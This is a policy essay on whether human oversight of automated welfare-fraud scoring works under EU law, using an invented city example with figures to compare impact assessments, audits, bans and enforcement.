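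The law can encourage humanwashing. Wilson and colleagues point out that the EU's proposed directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, left out systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to say that a human was involved. Under the GDPR, people may lose the right to an explanation of the software's logic once a human is involved, but they can still ask for a copy of their data, so Wilson and colleagues overstate the effect when they suggest that people lose the regulation's protection. Their paper does not measure how common humanwashing is or how often companies believe their own claims.

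### Is a weak check better than none?

Green asks agencies to show that oversight works in the office concerned. One reply is that most oversight has failed because organisations designed it badly. The EDPS often traces failures to poor implementation or a lack of control over the system. How counsellors perform with five minutes per interview is also little evidence of what they could do with half an hour. But anyone who says that good oversight is possible should be able to show that it works in the office concerned, as Green asks.

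A weak check can also catch gross errors. A supervisor who cannot tell whether a fraud score should be 0.6 or 0.7 will probably notice that a part-time cleaner has a recorded income of €180,000 a month. This is a good reason to keep a human supervisor but not to rely on one, because the office could also program the software to reject impossible incomes. People are more useful for catching obvious errors that nobody anticipated.

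Moving responsibility upwards puts it with people who can change the system, but it does not guarantee better decisions. In Australia, for example, senior officials kept the Robodebt scheme going despite legal warnings.

The EDPS supports human oversight but does not expect it to be sufficient. In its checklist, it warns against treating oversight as a "silver bullet" or a substitute for sound design, and says a system that needs frequent intervention should not be used. For software that only makes recommendations, the EDPS suggests a presumption of automation. If staff rely heavily on the recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone. The EDPS gives the example of a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to estimate the risk that suspects would reoffend. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool, so under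 the presumption the police should treat it as if it were deciding alone.

### Making the agency prove its case

Green instead proposes institutional oversight in two stages. First, an agency must justify using the software for this kind of decision and show with evidence that its proposed human oversight will work. If no such evidence exists, the agency must test how its staff make decisions with the software. Second, the public must be able to examine the justification, and the agency may adopt the software only after democratic approval. Green also wants to ban some uses.

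Under Green's proposal, an agency could not start using the software until it had shown that oversight worked. Currently, a claimant or an authority has to discover that oversight has failed, often years after the software came into use.

The evidence can be hard to interpret because people may disagree about which flags supervisors should have rejected. An agency that counts only flags on honest claimants as errors could report an excellent detection rate and still discriminate. The agency should therefore state in its justification what it counted as an error and allow others to object.

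The proposal is an example of **institutionalised distrust**. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Voters can remove politicians, and courts can overrule officials, in case people in power act badly. Applied to AI, this means not assuming that supervisors are competent or well-intentioned. An agency has to justify its choices in public, several people share the most serious decisions, separate bodies check one another, and those affected can go to court.

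Auditors also deserve some distrust. If a company chooses its own auditor, the auditor may go easy on it to get the next contract. Limiting how long one auditor can serve reduces that temptation, but a new auditor needs time to understand the software. In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) also want the people affected to take part in reviews. Those people might think of harms that neither the auditor nor the agency has experienced.

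### A city's fraud score

An imaginary city pays income support to 20,000 households. It buys software that flags possible fraud, and it suspends payments to each flagged household while staff investigate.

| | Single parents | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| Households | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Flags a year | 500 | 500 |
| Flags where staff confirm fraud | 50 (10%) | 100 (20%) |
| Needless investigations, as a share of households | 450 (11.3%) | 400 (2.5%) |

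Single parents face 450 needless investigations a year. At the same rate as everyone else, they would face 100, so the score causes 350 extra, or about 29 a month. The software's flags are right only half as often for single parents as for everyone else, so better evidence does not explain why it flags them more.

The software learned from old investigations, in which staff often visited single parents to look for an undeclared partner. It flags a second adult's name at an address as suspicious, even if that adult is a former partner who moved out without updating their records. A supervisor who reads one file sees a plausible reason to investigate. Most single parents are women, so the pattern may also be indirect sex discrimination.

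Supervisors have to reject 850 of the 1,000 flags. By the EDPS's rule, the city should not use the score in this way. The city could more easily defend a score with the same error rate if a flag led only to a telephone call and payments continued in the meantime.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, except when they use AI in critical infrastructure. The recitals list education, health care, social services and housing as examples. Any deployer must also carry out the assessment for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance. A private employer that ranks job applicants is usually exempt, although hiring software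 can harm rights just as seriously.

The assessment must describe:

- how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often;
- which groups it is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them;
- how the deployer will carry out human oversight in line with the provider's instructions; and
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including its arrangements for complaints.

The city could meet the oversight requirement by writing that a trained supervisor reviews every flag. Green calls for evidence that such reviews work, but Article 27 does not require it. The city must send the results to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment when circumstances change, according to the text published by Springlex, but it does not need the authority's approval to begin.

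An assessment could prevent all 350 extra investigations if its author thought of single parents and asked for the figures. But the author might instead list women, migrants and disabled people, find no mention of sex or nationality in the software's inputs, and conclude that the risk is low, missing the extra investigations completely. Article 27 also lets deployers rely on earlier assessments in similar cases, so the city might reuse one from a town whose software was trained on different investigations.

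Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, offers a more demanding method. It starts with planning and identifying the risks, then analyses and manages them, and it includes participation. A meeting with a single parents' group might have drawn attention to the former partners before anyone looked at the statistics. However, the method is guidance for EU-funded research projects and does not bind a city.

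The 2026 amendment kept these assessments, although some industry groups wanted to abolish them. It lets deployers refer to their data protection impact assessment instead of repeating material from it. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) warns that this could become a shortcut that narrows the assessment to data protection risks. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* expresses less concern, because deployers must still assess the impact on other rights, and ECNL had recommended such cross-references. The older law already treated the two assessments as complementary, so the change in wording may matter less than how closely authorities read what cities send them. A data protection assessment could conclude that the city keeps its claimants' data secure and uses it lawfully, yet never examine whom the software flags.

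The delay to the Act may do more damage. If the city started using its score in August 2027, about 1,050 extra investigations could take place before the 2030 deadline for public authorities' older systems.

### Independent audit

In an audit, someone outside the team that runs the system examines how it works in practice. An auditor with the city's records could quickly find the difference between single parents and other households, and check whether supervisors take longer to clear one group than the other. The EDPS recommends independent audits that cover the people operating the system as well as the software. The AI Act does not require an independent audit for a system like the city's, and the provider may assess its own product before selling it.

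Auditors would also have to interview claimants, because statistics would miss some harms. For example, an investigator might search a woman's bedroom for signs of a partner and then clear her of fraud. The log would show a correctly rejected flag, although the search may have violated her privacy. An audit also comes too late for anyone the system has already harmed.

Outside experts can help only if they have access and someone is required to act on their findings. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm but faced non-disclosure agreements and little engagement. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. If the city hires an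 auditor, the city should agree in advance to publish the report and answer each finding by a set date.

### Prohibition

Banning a use of AI prevents every violation that use would cause, including those nobody has thought to measure. Article 5 of the AI Act bans practices such as certain kinds of social scoring. The amending law raised the number of bans from eight to ten, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The two new bans, in force since 2 December 2026, concern AI that creates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

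None of the ten bans covers all benefit-fraud scores. The ban on social scoring could apply if the city penalised people for behaviour in an unrelated part of their lives, such as their posts on social media. Another ban covers predictions that someone will commit a crime, but only if they rest solely on profiling or personality traits. Even this ban can depend on what a human contributes, because it does not cover AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime.

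Banning the city's score would not necessarily protect single parents. The software learned to flag them from the city's own staff, who might go back to choosing whom to investigate as they did before. Their choices would be harder to audit than the software's. A ban makes most sense where no version of the practice would be acceptable. If the city could remove the unfair factor and still find fraud, a narrower rule against using that factor would protect single parents and leave the city a useful tool.

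### Authorities and associations

If the city does not correct the score itself, an authority can force it to. The market surveillance authority can demand changes to a system that breaks the AI Act or stop its use, and the data protection authority can prohibit unlawful processing. An order to stop matters more than a fine here because member states may exempt public bodies from fines under the Act.

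If a company built the score on its own general-purpose AI model, the Commission's AI Office would usually supervise the company under the amending law, while the national authority would remain responsible for the city. According to the recitals by the European Parliament and Council, the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act on a request from the national authority. Over four months, the score would cause another 117 needless investigations.

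Article 77 of the AI Act gives equality bodies and other public bodies that defend rights access to documents about high-risk systems. This could help them find the pattern without waiting for a parent to complain. The Commission proposed that these bodies send their requests through the market surveillance authority. The final recitals describe the changes to Article 77 as a way to reinforce cooperation, while EDRi lists the article among the safeguards that the amendment weakened or complicated.

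Associations can act when individuals cannot afford a lawsuit or do not know that others have the same problem. Civil society groups and a trade union challenged SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined data from several agencies to find possible benefit and tax fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the system violated human rights. Eguiluz and colleagues cite its lack of transparency and its disproportionate targeting of low-income communities.

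SyRI is also a problem for the second stage of Green's proposal, because the Dutch parliament had passed the law that authorised it. Elected representatives may approve a system that targets people with little political influence, perhaps including single parents on income support. Public approval works better if a court can still overrule it.

Associations need a legal route and money to bring a case. The EU law on collective consumer actions would not normally apply, because a city that pays benefits is not a trader. The GDPR lets associations represent people who ask them to, and lets member states allow associations to act without such a request. A court could then end the practice for all 4,000 single parents, although each might still have to claim compensation separately.

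### What each safeguard would cost the city

Suppose an investigation costs €500 (ten hours at €50 an hour) and the city recovers an average of €4,000 when it confirms fraud. Investigating other households then costs €250,000 a year and recovers €400,000. Investigating single parents costs the same but recovers only €200,000, so the unfair flags also lose the city money.

The other costs in the table are invented too, but the six-year figure for enforcement is realistic. The Dutch authority fined Uber six years after the first complaint, and it ruled on the childcare benefits model six years after the Eindhoven parents lost their payments. The law on SyRI was also about six years old when the court rejected it. Less contested cases may end sooner.

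| Safeguard | When it takes effect | Extra needless investigations by then | Direct cost to the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trial before adoption** | Before the first suspension, after a six-month delay | 0 | €102,000 |
| **Impact assessment** | Before the first suspension, after three weeks' work | 0 | €12,000 |
| **Prohibition** | Before the first suspension | 0 | €100,000 a year in lost net recoveries |
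| **Audit after one year** | After 15 months | About 440 | €40,000 |
| **Authority or court** | After six years | 2,100 | Legal fees |

The zeros hold only if the safeguard works, and the cost of the prohibition holds only if the city has no other way to find fraud. The extra investigations would cost about €220,000 before an audit took effect and €1.05 million before a court ruling. The families would go without their payments during the investigations.

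The trial would need a week's analysis, costing €2,000, and 200 investigations, costing €100,000. Half of the investigations would be of single parents. The city would keep paying everyone during the trial. It would expect to confirm 10 cases of fraud among single parents and 20 among others, which would bring in €120,000, more than the total cost of €102,000. Those numbers of cases are only just large enough to suggest that the difference between the groups is not due to chance, so a smaller city would need a longer trial or data from several cities.

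The week's analysis alone would show that the software flags 12.5% of single parents and 3.1% of other households. Adding it to the impact assessment would raise the assessment's cost from €12,000 to €14,000, and the city would no longer depend on the assessment's author to guess which group was at risk. The city would still have to repeat the comparison after updates, because a score that treats both groups equally in its first year may no longer do so two years later.

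Even if the city removed the whole difference, it would still needlessly investigate 100 single parents and 400 other households every year. The city could use the safeguards in the table to count these households, but somebody would have to open each file to identify them.
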